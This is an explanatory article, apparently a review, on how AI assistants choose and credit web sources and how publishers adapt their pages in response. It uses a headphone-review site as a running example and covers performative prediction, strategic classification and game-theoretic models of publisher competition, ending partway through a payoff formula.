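# How an AI assistant's choice of sources changes what people write and publish

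## How an assistant chooses its sources and why writers respond

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity can answer a question by searching the web, reading some of the pages they find and writing a reply in their own words, usually with links to a few of those pages. Google's search engine does something similar with AI Overviews, short written answers that often appear above the ordinary list of results. Each of these systems needs rules for which pages to retrieve, use and credit. Engineers write some of these rules, and a model learns others in training. Together, the rules form the assistant's source-selection policy.

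An assistant's citation policy matters to publishers, meaning anyone who puts pages on the web and gains when people see them, including newspapers, shops and forum users. Publishers notice which pages assistants cite and adjust their own. Assistants then search a web that their policies have helped to shape. A rule that picked out good pages last year may do worse next year because publishers have learned it, or it may do better if they responded by writing more useful pages. Anyone designing a citation policy has to consider how it will perform both before and after publishers adjust.

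Suppose a small site reviews headphones. Its two writers buy every pair they review, wear it for a few weeks and measure how much noise it blocks. The site earns money from advertising and from commissions that shops pay when a reader follows a link and buys. A traveller asks an assistant which headphones to get for long flights.

### From question to citation

An assistant's choice of sources begins with whether to search at all. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Otherwise the model answers from its training, and it can recommend a brand of headphones without crediting any page.

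If the assistant does search, it rarely uses the traveller's own words. ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about the latest cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after the initial results, for something narrower, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". The user's rough location and saved memories can also affect the wording. Google's version, which it calls "query fan-out", runs several related searches at the same time. A question about a weedy lawn might produce separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, repeatedly sent the same questions to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini and recorded the searches. Both models wrote new queries each time, and ChatGPT's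 sometimes added the current year or a brand that was not in the question. The headphone site therefore competes for searches that no person typed and that its owners mostly cannot see.

The next step, retrieval, picks candidate pages and ranks them. To be eligible, a page must be in Google's search index and qualify for display with a snippet, a short extract of its text. OpenAI asks sites to admit its crawler, OAI-SearchBot, a program that fetches pages for a search system. OpenAI says only that its ranking uses "multiple factors" to find relevant and reliable results, and it doesn't guarantee placement. Developers who build products on an assistant can set part of the policy themselves. Anthropic, for example, lets them cap the number of searches and list the websites that Claude may or may not draw on. A developer who allows only five consumer magazines excludes the headphone site before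 the search begins. Chen and Koudas attribute far more of the difference in citations among a website's pages to retrieval than to the pages' measured properties.

A retrieved page still has to reach the model in readable form. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, sort the ways in which a page can drop out:

- The system cannot take the page in. If the headphone site shows its noise measurements in a widget that needs JavaScript to load, the figures may never arrive. Menus and boilerplate can also swamp the text.
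- The text does not address the question. Tian and colleagues give the case of someone asking about US tax deadlines and a page about British ones. A headphone review that covers music quality and never mentions aircraft noise has the same trouble.
- The answer is there, but the page presents it badly, for instance in one sentence after three pages of background.
- The cause lies outside the page. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once and may cut the relevant part, or it may prefer a better-known source with the same facts.

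Some assistants filter search results before the model reads them. Anthropic's *网页搜索工具* describes newer versions of Claude's search tool in which the model can write and run code to discard irrelevant material from the results. OpenAI's *Web search* notes that a reasoning model can also refine its searches as it reads.

The model then writes its answer, and the system attaches credit. In OpenAI's interface for developers, each citation gives the page's address and title and marks the part of the answer where the model used the page. ChatGPT's "Sources" panel can list cited pages together with other relevant links, so an answer need not rest on every page in the panel. An answer can also depend on a site that gets no credit. For example, an assistant may take the headphone site's noise figures from a magazine that reprinted them and credit the magazine. Tian and colleagues therefore separate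 citation, which is whether a page gets credit, from contribution, which is the share of the answer attributed to it. A policy could reward either, and publishers would have reason to write differently depending on which it rewarded.

### What a publisher gains from a citation, and what it loses

A cited site gains most directly from visits. According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, ChatGPT adds a tag to the links it shows, which lets a site's owner count the readers who arrive that way. Those readers see the headphone site's advertisements and may buy through its shop links. A citation can also build the site's reputation among people who never click but see its name next to a recommendation. A headphone manufacturer, by contrast, sells more when the answer names its product, whether or not the link goes to its own website, so it may care more about what reviewers and forum users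 write than about its own pages.

Payment is a newer motive. In November, Guaglione (2026) reported in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo would pay a blanket fee to the Internet Licensing Collective, which shares it among publishers according to how Yahoo's AI search engine uses their content. Deck (2026), quoting the same article for Nieman Lab, highlighted that a publisher may receive less when an AI product uses its content to check a fact than when the product displays the content and names the publisher. Davies and Guaglione (2026) found in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google's own pilot pays when content "significantly" contributes to an AI answer, and that participants see a monthly sum but not how Google calculated it.

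Payments to publishers vary enormously. Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, put the top direct deals at up to $50 million a year and noted that most go to the largest groups. A two-person headphone site will not get a deal like that. But where being credited affects the payment, a change in citation policy changes a publisher's income even if nobody clicks a link.

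Despite these gains, publishers can lose visits. Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes the older arrangement as an implicit exchange in which publishers left their content open and search engines helped people find it. If the traveller learns from the assistant which headphones to buy, he or she may have no reason to open the review. The Media Copilot's *What publishers should get from AI besides money* (2026) lists three losses for a publisher in that case: an advertising impression, a chance to sell a subscription and information about what readers want. The headphone site also loses its commission. Many publishers already report falling traffic from search.

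Assistants' operators have begun to replace some of the lost information with reports about the assistants. In June 2026 Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced figures on how often a site appears in AI features. Google's guide for site owners also describes "impression share", which is how often AI answers to a group of queries include a link to the site, and suggests that owners with a low share on a core topic update their pages or write new ones. Such reports are useful to honest publishers, and they also help any publisher work out more quickly what the policy rewards.

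### The responses open to a publisher

The easiest response is to reword or reformat a page. The headphone site could retitle a comparison of two models "Which headphones block the most noise on a long flight?" It could also add a summary box, a block of frequently asked questions or structured data, which are machine-readable labels for a page's contents. If the writers tested the headphones against aircraft noise, the new title helps readers find the results. If they did not, it only raises the page's chance of being cited. The same edit is usually called improvement in the first case, because it makes the page both more useful and more likely to score well, and gaming in the second, because it changes only the score.

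A site can also change what it writes about. The headphone reviewers might drop studio equipment, which assistants rarely search for, and spend the time on travel headphones instead. A less scrupulous owner might generate a separate page for every search an assistant could make. Google counts this as spam when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

Software can now do part of the work of copying a successful page. AgentGEO, the system that Tian and colleagues built, compares an uncited page with the highest-ranked cited rival, identifies a likely disadvantage, edits a copy of the uncited page and asks the assistant the question again. It repeats this until the assistant cites the page or it reaches its limit on attempts.

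Some responses don't involve changing the publisher's own site. If assistants favour a certain forum, reviewers can post their findings there, and a manufacturer can pay people to praise its products there. Google advises site owners against seeking "inauthentic" mentions, saying that its ranking and spam systems limit their value.

A site can also use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay out. OpenAI runs one crawler for search and another, GPTBot, for training, so an owner can admit the first and exclude the second. OpenAI may still show a blocked page's title and link in its Atlas browser if it learns of the page elsewhere, and PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* quotes the company as warning that robots.txt rules "may not apply" when a user's request triggers the visit. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights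 for website owners* introduced a separate way to opt out of Google's AI search features, starting with a test in the UK. A site that opts out gets no visits from those features, though Google promises that the choice won't hurt the site in ordinary results.

Publishers who refuse AI crawlers do not get their old visits back, because the assistant still answers the traveller using other people's pages. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which reputable publishers who restrict AI crawlers lose more traffic, and the answers get worse without their pages.

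Finally, the reviewers can test fewer headphones or stop testing them. An assistant could keep citing their old reviews for some time, so its answers would get worse mainly for newer headphones.

### Generative engine optimization

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing pages so that assistants cite them or mention a brand more often. The name is modeled on search engine optimization (SEO), the older practice of raising a page's position in a ranked list of links. The headphone site can look up its position in that list for a given search, and a reader who sees it in fifth place may still choose it. An assistant makes much of that choice for the reader. It rewrites queries, cites a few pages, and may cite different ones when someone repeats the question.

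Tian and colleagues state the publisher's problem formally. Let *d* be the page, *Q* the range of questions relevant to it and *G* the assistant. For a question *q*, V(*q*, *d*, *G*) is 1 if the assistant cites the page and 0 if it does not. The publisher looks for a revised page *d′* that maximizes the average of V(*q*, *d′*, *G*) over *Q*, while keeping its similarity to the original above some threshold so that it does not become a different document. The publisher uses an average because it cannot know how the next user will phrase the question.

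Google disputes that this calls for a new trade. Its AI features use the same index and ranking systems as its ordinary search, and in a guide released in May, Google (2026) tells site owners not to bother with special files for AI, splitting text into small chunks or rewriting it for machines. It recommends first-hand reviews over summaries of what others have written, which would suit the headphone site. But Google has an interest in how publishers behave, and its advice describes only its own systems. Grossman and colleagues point out that it is disputed whether GEO works at all, and Chen and Koudas object that most GEO studies fix the set of retrieved pages in advance and so test only the last part of the pipeline.

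### Two meanings of stability

This description of the publisher's problem treats the assistant as fixed. AgentGEO also tests each edit against the same rival pages. In practice, both the assistant and the rival pages can change, and "stability" can refer to either.

Publishers may respond to their rivals even when the assistant's citation policy stays the same. The headphone site rewrites its review and wins the citation. The magazine that lost it copies the new layout and wins it back, and the site rewrites again. The pages are in equilibrium (in game theory, a pure Nash equilibrium) if no publisher gains by changing its own page while the others keep theirs. Some citation rules may lead publishers to an equilibrium, while others may keep them rewriting forever.

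Suppose the assistant operator's policy favours reviews with measured noise figures, because such figures used to be a sign of careful testing. Publishers respond by copying numbers from manufacturers' brochures. The policy then no longer picks out the careful testers, so the operator has reason to replace it. A policy is stable if it is still the best choice for the pages that exist after publishers have responded to it.

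Either kind of stability can occur without the other. Every headphone site might settle on brochure figures and have nothing to gain from changing again, while the operator urgently wants a new rule. Or two equally good reviews might keep trading places indefinitely as their writers make small changes to the titles, even though no other rule would serve readers better at any point.

A stable policy can also be a poor one. The optimal policy is the one with the best result once publishers' responses are counted, but the operator may be tempted to abandon it. For example, an assistant might keep headphone testers in business by crediting them even when a magazine's summary of their work is easier to read. Once the tests exist, citing the summary gives the traveller a slightly better answer today. If the operator keeps choosing the summary for that reason, there will be fewer tests.

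### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers can use mathematical models to prove that a rule leads to equilibrium, or that it cannot, under stated assumptions about what publishers know and want, but not to show that real publishers fit those assumptions. In repeated contests, where people or language models revise texts to win a ranking or a citation, researchers can observe adaptation directly, though for small stakes and on few topics. Rewriting a single page in an experiment can isolate the effect of the edit, but it gives little evidence about what happens when every rival makes the same edit. Researchers can also use simulations to compare whole policies under identical conditions, but the results depend on how realistically the simulated writers behave.

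The history of search engines shows how publishers behaved over many years with their income at risk, which laboratory studies do not. However, other things changed during those years, and the reward was a place in a list of links rather than a citation in an answer. Researchers can also measure what deployed assistants cite now, or search the web for pages written to attract citations, but the patterns they find may have several causes. Publishers can explain why they changed a page, which a crawl of the web can't reveal, though they may misjudge what worked, and some of them sell GEO services.

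## Theory of rules that change the pages they judge

Economists were studying predictions that alter their own outcomes decades before the web. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because people would act on any authoritative forecast and so change what it had predicted. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, as did Herbert Simon, that a published forecast can still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, present Simon's argument as a square graph, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome it causes on the vertical axis. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal at some point, where the forecast equals the outcome.

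An assistant that chooses sources makes this kind of forecast, because it estimates which pages will help the person who asked, and publishers respond to its estimates.

### Stable and optimal policies

In ordinary machine learning, training sets a model's parameters, such as the weight it gives to each feature of a page, to minimize average error on data from a fixed source. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) let the data depend on the model. They write θ for the parameters and D(θ) for the data that exist once people have responded to θ, and they call D the distribution map. For an assistant, θ would be its source-selection policy and D(θ) the pages that publishers write under that policy.

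The performative risk of a policy is its average loss on the pages it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over pages *z* drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of error, and *z* is a page's features together with whether the page proved useful. Because θ appears twice, a new policy changes both the assistant's estimates of usefulness and the pages it judges.

In these terms, the optimal policy is the one with the lowest performative risk. A stable policy stays the same when it is retrained on the pages it has brought about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model even when a better one exists. An operator can check for stability with data from the current policy alone. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that to check for optimality, the operator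 would have to know how every other policy would perform on the pages it would produce.

In practice, people usually handle changing data by retraining. They put a policy into use, collect the resulting pages, find the best policy for those pages, and repeat.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant judges a headphone review only by whether it has a box of measured statistics. Let *X* be +1 if the page has a box and −1 if it doesn't. A page is useful with probability 1/2 + (0.3 + *s*·*w*)*X*, where *w* is the weight the assistant puts on the box and *s* is the strength and direction of the writers' response. The assistant predicts 1/2 + *wX*. Its loss is the squared difference between that prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a useful page and 0 for a useless one. Perdomo and colleagues use the same formula for a biased coin.

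Before the assistant starts using boxes to judge pages, 80% of the pages with a box are useful, as are 20% of those without. The best weight for these pages is 0.3, which gives an expected loss of 0.16. Suppose *s* is −0.5 because careless writers start pasting in figures from brochures. Once the assistant uses the weight 0.3, only 65% of the pages with a box are useful, against 35% of the others. The assistant still predicts 80% and 20%, so its expected loss rises to 0.25, the same as if it ignored the box and gave every page a 50% chance of being useful.

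The operator retrains on the new pages and gets a weight of 0.15. Writers then have less reason to fake a box, so the box becomes more informative, and retraining again raises the weight to 0.225. The next two weights are 0.1875 and about 0.206, and the weights converge to 0.2. At that weight, 70% of pages with a box are useful, which matches the assistant's prediction.

The optimal weight is lower once writers have responded. The average loss is then 0.25 − 0.6*w* + (1 − 2*s*)*w*², which is smallest at *w* = 0.15 when *s* = −0.5.

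| Weight on the box | Why an operator might choose it | Loss after writers respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the box | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | Optimal | 0.205 |
| 0.2 | Stable | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | Best on the old pages | 0.25 |

An operator who starts with a weight of 0.15 will be tempted to raise it, because 72.5% of pages with a box are useful and the assistant predicts only 65%. A weight of 0.225 would cut the loss on those pages to about 0.199, but after writers respond to the new weight, the loss is 0.216.

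If *s* is −1.2, retraining does not settle. The weight goes from 0.3 to −0.06, at which point the assistant marks pages down for having a box. It then goes to 0.372, −0.146, 0.476 and −0.271. One more round would require a probability above 1, so the formula no longer applies. A stable weight exists at about 0.136, but each round moves the weight to the other side of it and 1.2 times as far away.

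When *s* is positive, the box becomes more informative as the assistant relies on it more. For *s* = 0.1, retraining settles at a weight of one third, while the optimal weight is 0.375, so an operator who only retrains relies on the box too little.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable policy if ε < γ/β. The three quantities are:

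- ε, the sensitivity, which limits how far the data can move for a given change in policy. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if both were heaps of soil.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss, which is the least curvature the loss has as the policy changes. With a large γ, moving away from the best policy quickly becomes costly.
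- β, the smoothness, which limits how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss.

The proof follows one round of retraining. If the policy changes by a distance *d*, the data move by at most ε*d*, and the slope of the loss changes by at most βε*d*. Since the slope rises at a rate of at least γ around the best policy, the new best policy lies at most (εβ/γ)*d* from the old one. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round changes the policy less than the one before. In the box example, if the share of pages with a box stays the same, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the size of *s*, so the condition holds when *s* is between −1 and 1. With *s* = −0.5, the distance to the stable weight halves each round.

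Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which the loss is linear, so it has no curvature, and retraining jumps forever between the two most extreme policies, however weakly the data respond. Without smoothness, a small change in the data can move the best policy arbitrarily far. When ε reaches γ/β, the policy can overshoot, as it does with *s* = −1.2.

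If an outcome changes abruptly as the prediction changes, there may be no stable policy. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. Then no prediction is right, and retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where students below a cutoff get extra help and the chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. An assistant that cites only pages above some score would also create a cutoff for publishers.

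When the data respond weakly, an operator loses little by settling for a stable policy instead of the optimal one. Under similar conditions, Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal policies lie within 2*L*ε/γ of each other, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For strong responses, Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a remedy that requires part of the outcome to be independent of the model, like the 0.3 in the example. The operator adds a penalty of δ times the square of the weight to the loss, which discourages heavy reliance on the box. Retraining then converges whenever the size of *s* is below 1 + δ. With *s* = −1.2 and δ = 1, the weight converges to 0.094 instead of swinging wildly, close to the optimal weight of 0.088.

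To choose the penalty, the operator needs some idea of *s*, which Hardt shows can be calculated from two rounds of retraining. In the example, the weight first fell by 0.15 and then rose by 0.075, and the second change divided by the first is −0.5. This method works even where retraining would never settle. But it assumes that nothing else changed between the rounds. That is doubtful for assistants, since Chen and Koudas found that the assistants' retrieval and model knowledge shift from week to week.

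When no single policy is stable, Farina and Perdomo let the operator choose at random among several. In the cutoff case, the operator could switch between predictions just above and just below one half. Half of the outcomes would be 0 and half 1, and no single prediction would do better than one half on those outcomes. More generally, they prove that a random mixture of the successive policies from any "no-regret" method is close to stable, however outcomes respond to the policy. A method has no regret if, over time, its average loss is no worse than that of the best fixed policy on the same data. The mixture can still be far from optimal.

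### Publishers who weigh the cost of a change

The distribution map can describe any response by publishers, but it does not explain why they make it. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) derive the response from costs and gains. In their game, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting, and another, Contestant, may then alter his features at a cost. He does so only if acceptance is worth more to him than the change costs. Their example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

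An assistant can defend its rule by anticipating how sites will change their pages to meet it. Suppose it wants to cite reviews that originally had at least ten measured figures, each extra figure costs a publisher $10, and a citation is worth $50. If the assistant asks for ten figures, a site with six will add four more. If it asks for fourteen, that site would have to spend $80 and gives up, while a site with ten spends $40 and qualifies. The stricter rule selects the right pages, but sites that already had ten figures must pay for four more that the assistant never needed. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) showed that such defences benefit the institution but harm the people it judges.

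Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute a nearly optimal rule when costs are "separable", meaning roughly that each state has a price and a change costs the difference, as with books. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They also tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier when there was even a small amount of gaming, including when they had estimated the spammers' costs badly.

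Perdomo and colleagues treat this game as a special case of performative prediction, in which Jury's best rule is the optimal policy. But the game scores Jury against what Contestant was like before responding to the rule, so a family that bought books and read them would count as having gamed it.

### Gaming and improvement

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes improvement from gaming by comparing the average quality of people or pages before and after they respond to a rule. If their responses raise the average, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming. In the paper's example, a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule raises skill if contributing makes people better engineers. But if skilled engineers merely happen to contribute more, applicants can add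 contributions without learning anything. The company's records could look the same in both cases.

A rule can encourage improvement even when it uses a feature that improves nothing by itself. A statistics box does not make headphone advice better, but if an assistant accepted only boxes with raw recordings attached, and testing a pair of headphones were easier than forging a recording, writers would test more headphones so they could include the box. Miller and colleagues prove a version of this with a cost function under which changing the feature together with its cause is easier than changing the feature alone.

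They also prove that designing rules that reliably encourage improvement is as hard as discovering which features cause quality. An operator therefore needs experiments, or some other knowledge of cause and effect, to choose such a rule, and cannot rely only on finding what useful pages have in common.

Knowing how accurate a rule is does not replace that knowledge. In the box example, if half of all pages have a box, then half of all pages are useful at every weight and for every *s*. The loss varies between 0.16 and 0.25 only because the box becomes a better or worse indicator of which pages are useful. Even a positive *s* doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has improved a review, since it could arise if careful writers added boxes and careless ones removed theirs. Miller and colleagues add that the word "gaming" usually reflects the point of view of whoever runs the system.

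### Who leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of rule and response depends on how often each side adjusts. Strategic classification treats the rule as coming first, which fits a spam filter that stays in place for months. Spammers have time to find the emails that get past it, so its designer should plan for their response. If the designer instead retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, each new version will mostly meet a filter that has already adapted to it. Spammers then do best to plan for the designer's response. The slower side effectively leads, because it has to choose knowing that the faster side will react.

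Zrnic and colleagues prove that simple learning methods reach the equilibrium in which the slower side leads, if the two sides' speeds differ enough. They also show that leading is not always an advantage. When the operator fits a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, and people can change their features but not their true quality, both sides prefer the outcome where the people lead.

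With assistants, either the operator or the publisher could be the faster side. An operator that revises its policy daily would be faster than a two-person headphone site that rewrites its reviews twice a year. Software such as AgentGEO could make the publisher faster, and the operator would then do better to choose a policy for the pages it expects than to keep revising it in response to the pages it sees.

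### Performative power

How much an operator should care about any of this depends on how far it can move publishers. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in participants' data that any of its available actions would cause:

P = the maximum, over actions *f*, of the average expected distance between *z*(*u*) and *z*_*f*(*u*)

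Here *z*(*u*) is participant *u*'s current data, and *z*_*f*(*u*) is what that data would be if the firm took action *f*. If the participants are viewers, *z* can be the time they spend watching. If they are creators, *z* can be the features of their videos. For an assistant and its publishers, *z* would describe the publishers' pages.

A firm with this power can lower its loss by learning (fitting the data it has) or by steering (changing people's behavior so that the data suit it better). Suppose the assistant in the box example lowers its weight from the stable 0.2 to the optimal 0.15. Its loss on the existing pages rises from 0.21 to 0.2125, then falls to 0.205 as writers fake fewer boxes. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering, so an assistant that publishers ignore may as well train on the pages it finds. In their market model,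 a monopoly can have great power, while two firms offering perfect substitutes can have none. Steering may not benefit readers. For example, a video platform could reward creators for being consistent only because consistent videos make its revenue easier to predict.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured one form of this power in web search. They built a browser extension, Powermeter, that rearranged Google and Bing results before the user saw them, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. Between September 2023 and January 2024, they recorded about 57,000 clicks by 85 people, nearly all on Google. When the extension swapped the first two Google results, the share of clicks on Google's original top result fell from 43% to 24%. Moving that result down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On searches with a shopping box, a one-place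 drop combined with ads and boxes above the results reduced its clicks by 66%.

In every order tested, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore call all the rankings they tried close to performatively stable. An operator that judged its ranking by clicks alone could conclude that any of several different orders was right. Quality still mattered somewhat, since Google's own first choice drew more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension put them there.

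The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so the exact percentages may not hold for the public. The experiment also measured an operator's power over searchers, and no publisher rewrote a page because of it. But it shows how much traffic an operator can move by reordering results, and that power gives publishers a strong reason to respond.

### Where an assistant strains the assumptions

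A statistics box is one feature, but a real page has thousands of words, and its owner can reword it without changing the information. *Think Before Writing* (2026) criticises optimization methods that edit text directly, because they confuse wording with information. It instead describes a page by high-level features of its content and structure. A list of these features would make it easier to say how much a page has changed, but publishers can still respond in ways that the list leaves out.

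The convergence theorem also requires a loss with a single well-defined minimum, which large language models generally lack. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) derives conditions for some nonlinear models, using a different definition of sensitivity and a setting that the model's user controls. Nobody has shown that a commercial assistant meets these conditions.

Kehrenberg and colleagues spell out another assumption, that the world's response depends only on the current model and not on earlier ones. This may not hold for the web, where old pages persist. A site that has paid for statistics boxes may leave them up long after assistants stop rewarding them, so going back to an earlier policy would not bring back the earlier web. Farina and Perdomo extend their result on mixtures to data that depend on the whole history of policies.

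Much of the theory also assumes that publishers can see the rule, whereas assistants' policies are largely hidden. According to *From Experience to Skill* (2026), creators cannot easily tell whether an assistant has used, ignored or misattributed their work. They respond to their guesses about the policy, so the same policy may produce different pages as those guesses change. Secrecy makes gaming harder, but Hardt and colleagues warned in their work on strategic classification that outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. Secrecy can also hurt the operator. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* defines a "price of opacity", the extra prediction error that comes from hiding a rule designed to resist gaming, and gives a condition under which publishing the rule is better. *Oneshot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024) notes that most of the theory assumes the operator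 knows exactly how people will respond, but in practice the operator has to guess too.

Finally, publishers write for several assistants at once, and they compete with one another in ways that a single distribution map leaves out. Suppose two assistants both use the statistics box, and each one's weight affects writers with *s* = −0.6. Either assistant could safely retrain alone. If both start at the same weight and retrain together on the same pages, their effects add up to −1.2 and the weights swing further each time. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives conditions under which several models that retrain at once will converge. These conditions limit how sensitive the data can be to all the models' parameters together, so an operator that tested only its own effect on publishers could not tell whether they held.

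## Game theory of publishers competing for citations

Game theory can describe the competition among publishers that a distribution map leaves out. Researchers using it take the citation rule as fixed and ask whether publishers who keep revising their pages to beat their rivals will ever stop and, if they do, whether readers are well served.

### The most relevant page first

Most search engines follow the probability ranking principle, which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977. They estimate how likely each page is to be relevant and put the most likely first. This ranking is best for the person searching if one page's relevance doesn't depend on another's and all users value relevance in the same way. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) explains that search methods differ mainly in how they estimate relevance. Some count matching words, and others compare numerical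 representations of the question and the page. An assistant that gives all its credit to the closest page applies the same principle to citations.

The principle takes the existing pages as given. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) describes a page that has some sections found nowhere else and others on subjects that many pages cover. Its publisher cares mostly about searches for the common subjects. If the page ranks low for those, the publisher may cut the unique sections to raise its ranking, and people who later search for the unique material will not find it.

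Ben Basat and colleagues measured such losses by comparing the worst equilibrium under a ranking rule with the best result that publishers could have delivered. The probability ranking principle is still optimal if each page covers one topic and every publisher writes equally well about everything. It is no longer optimal when publishers are better at some topics than others, or when a page can cover several topics. In some of these cases, a partly random ranking serves readers better.

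*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018) gives an example in which two publishers with unequal skills produce lower average quality than they could. Half of all searches are about topic 1, 30% about topic 2 and 20% about topic 3. Each publisher writes one page. The first would write pages of quality 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 on the three topics, and the second 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. The second publisher takes topic 1. The first could write a very good page on topic 3, but it writes a mediocre one on topic 2 because that gets more views. Average quality over all searches, counting an unanswered search as zero, is then 0.57, compared with 0.61 if the first publisher had chosen topic 3. If the ranking rule stays the same but publishers earn money from clicks instead of views, and better pages get more clicks, the first publisher chooses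 topic 3.

### A rule that sometimes shows nothing

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) proves that if a recommendation system must always show something, no rule for choosing items can both be fair and guarantee an equilibrium among publishers. Fairness here requires, among other things, that the system never show a useless item, give equally good items the same chance of being shown, and give the best item a higher chance than the rest.

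Their proof is a version of rock, paper, scissors. Suppose two publishers each write one of three kinds of headphone review, which satisfy three equally large groups of readers to different degrees:

| | Travellers | Commuters | Runners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Review B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Review C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

If the system shows each group the review that suits it best, A beats B by two groups to one, B beats C, and C beats A. Whichever publisher is behind can switch to the review that beats its rival's, and if both write the same review, either one gains by switching. Splitting the contested group between the two reviews doesn't remove the incentive to switch, because the better review must still get more than half of that group.

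Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's solution uses the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result according to what each participant adds. The system shows each review with a probability equal to the amount it raises the best satisfaction available to the reader, averaged over every order in which the reviews could arrive. For the runners, when one publisher has written A and the other B, the reviews can arrive in two orders. If B arrives first, it adds 0.6 and A adds another 0.3. If A arrives first, it adds 0.9 and B adds nothing. The system therefore shows A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3, and shows neither in the remaining 10% of cases.

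Over all three groups, the publishers of A and B now get 1.2 each. Publishers of any two different reviews would get the same, whereas two publishers of the same review would get 0.75 each, so any pair of different reviews is an equilibrium. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz proved more generally that publishers who keep making profitable changes under this rule always reach an equilibrium. An assistant could imitate the rule by sometimes answering without citing anyone, though publishers might consider that unfair.

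Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In their game, publishers always eventually stop changing their pages under the probability ranking principle, but may keep changing them forever under some other rules. The two results are compatible because the publishers have different choices. In this game, each page covers one topic at a fixed quality, so a publisher cannot please one group of readers at the expense of another or narrowly outrank a rival with a small edit. A rule's stability therefore depends partly on what publishers can change.

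### Two publishers and one question

Publishers on the web can change their pages a little or a lot. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) represents each page as a point in space. In a simple case of the model, the space is a line from 0 to 1, and the page that would best answer the question is at 1. Two publishers start at 0, with the pages they would write if they had no rivals. A publisher that moves to *x* loses *x*² for departing from its own material. Getting all the credit is worth 1.

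Under the winner-takes-all rule, both publishers start at 0 and share the credit, so each has 0.5. Suppose they move in steps of 0.1. The first publisher moves to 0.1, takes all the credit and has 0.99 after costs. The second moves to 0.2 and has 0.96. They keep overtaking each other until one is at 0.9 and the other at 0.8. The publisher at 0.8 now has a cost of 0.64 and no credit, and moving to 1 would cost as much as the citation is worth, so it goes back to 0. The leader can now win with 0.1, so it drops to that. Then the other moves to 0.2 and the cycle repeats.

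Madmon and colleagues proved that this game has no equilibrium whenever going all the way to 1 costs more than half the value of the citation. If it cost less, both publishers could stay at 1 and share the credit.

The linear rule with a slope of 1/2 ends the race. A publisher at *x* whose rival is at *y* gets this payoff:

1/2 + 1/2 × [(1 − *y*)² − (1 − *x*)²] − *x*²

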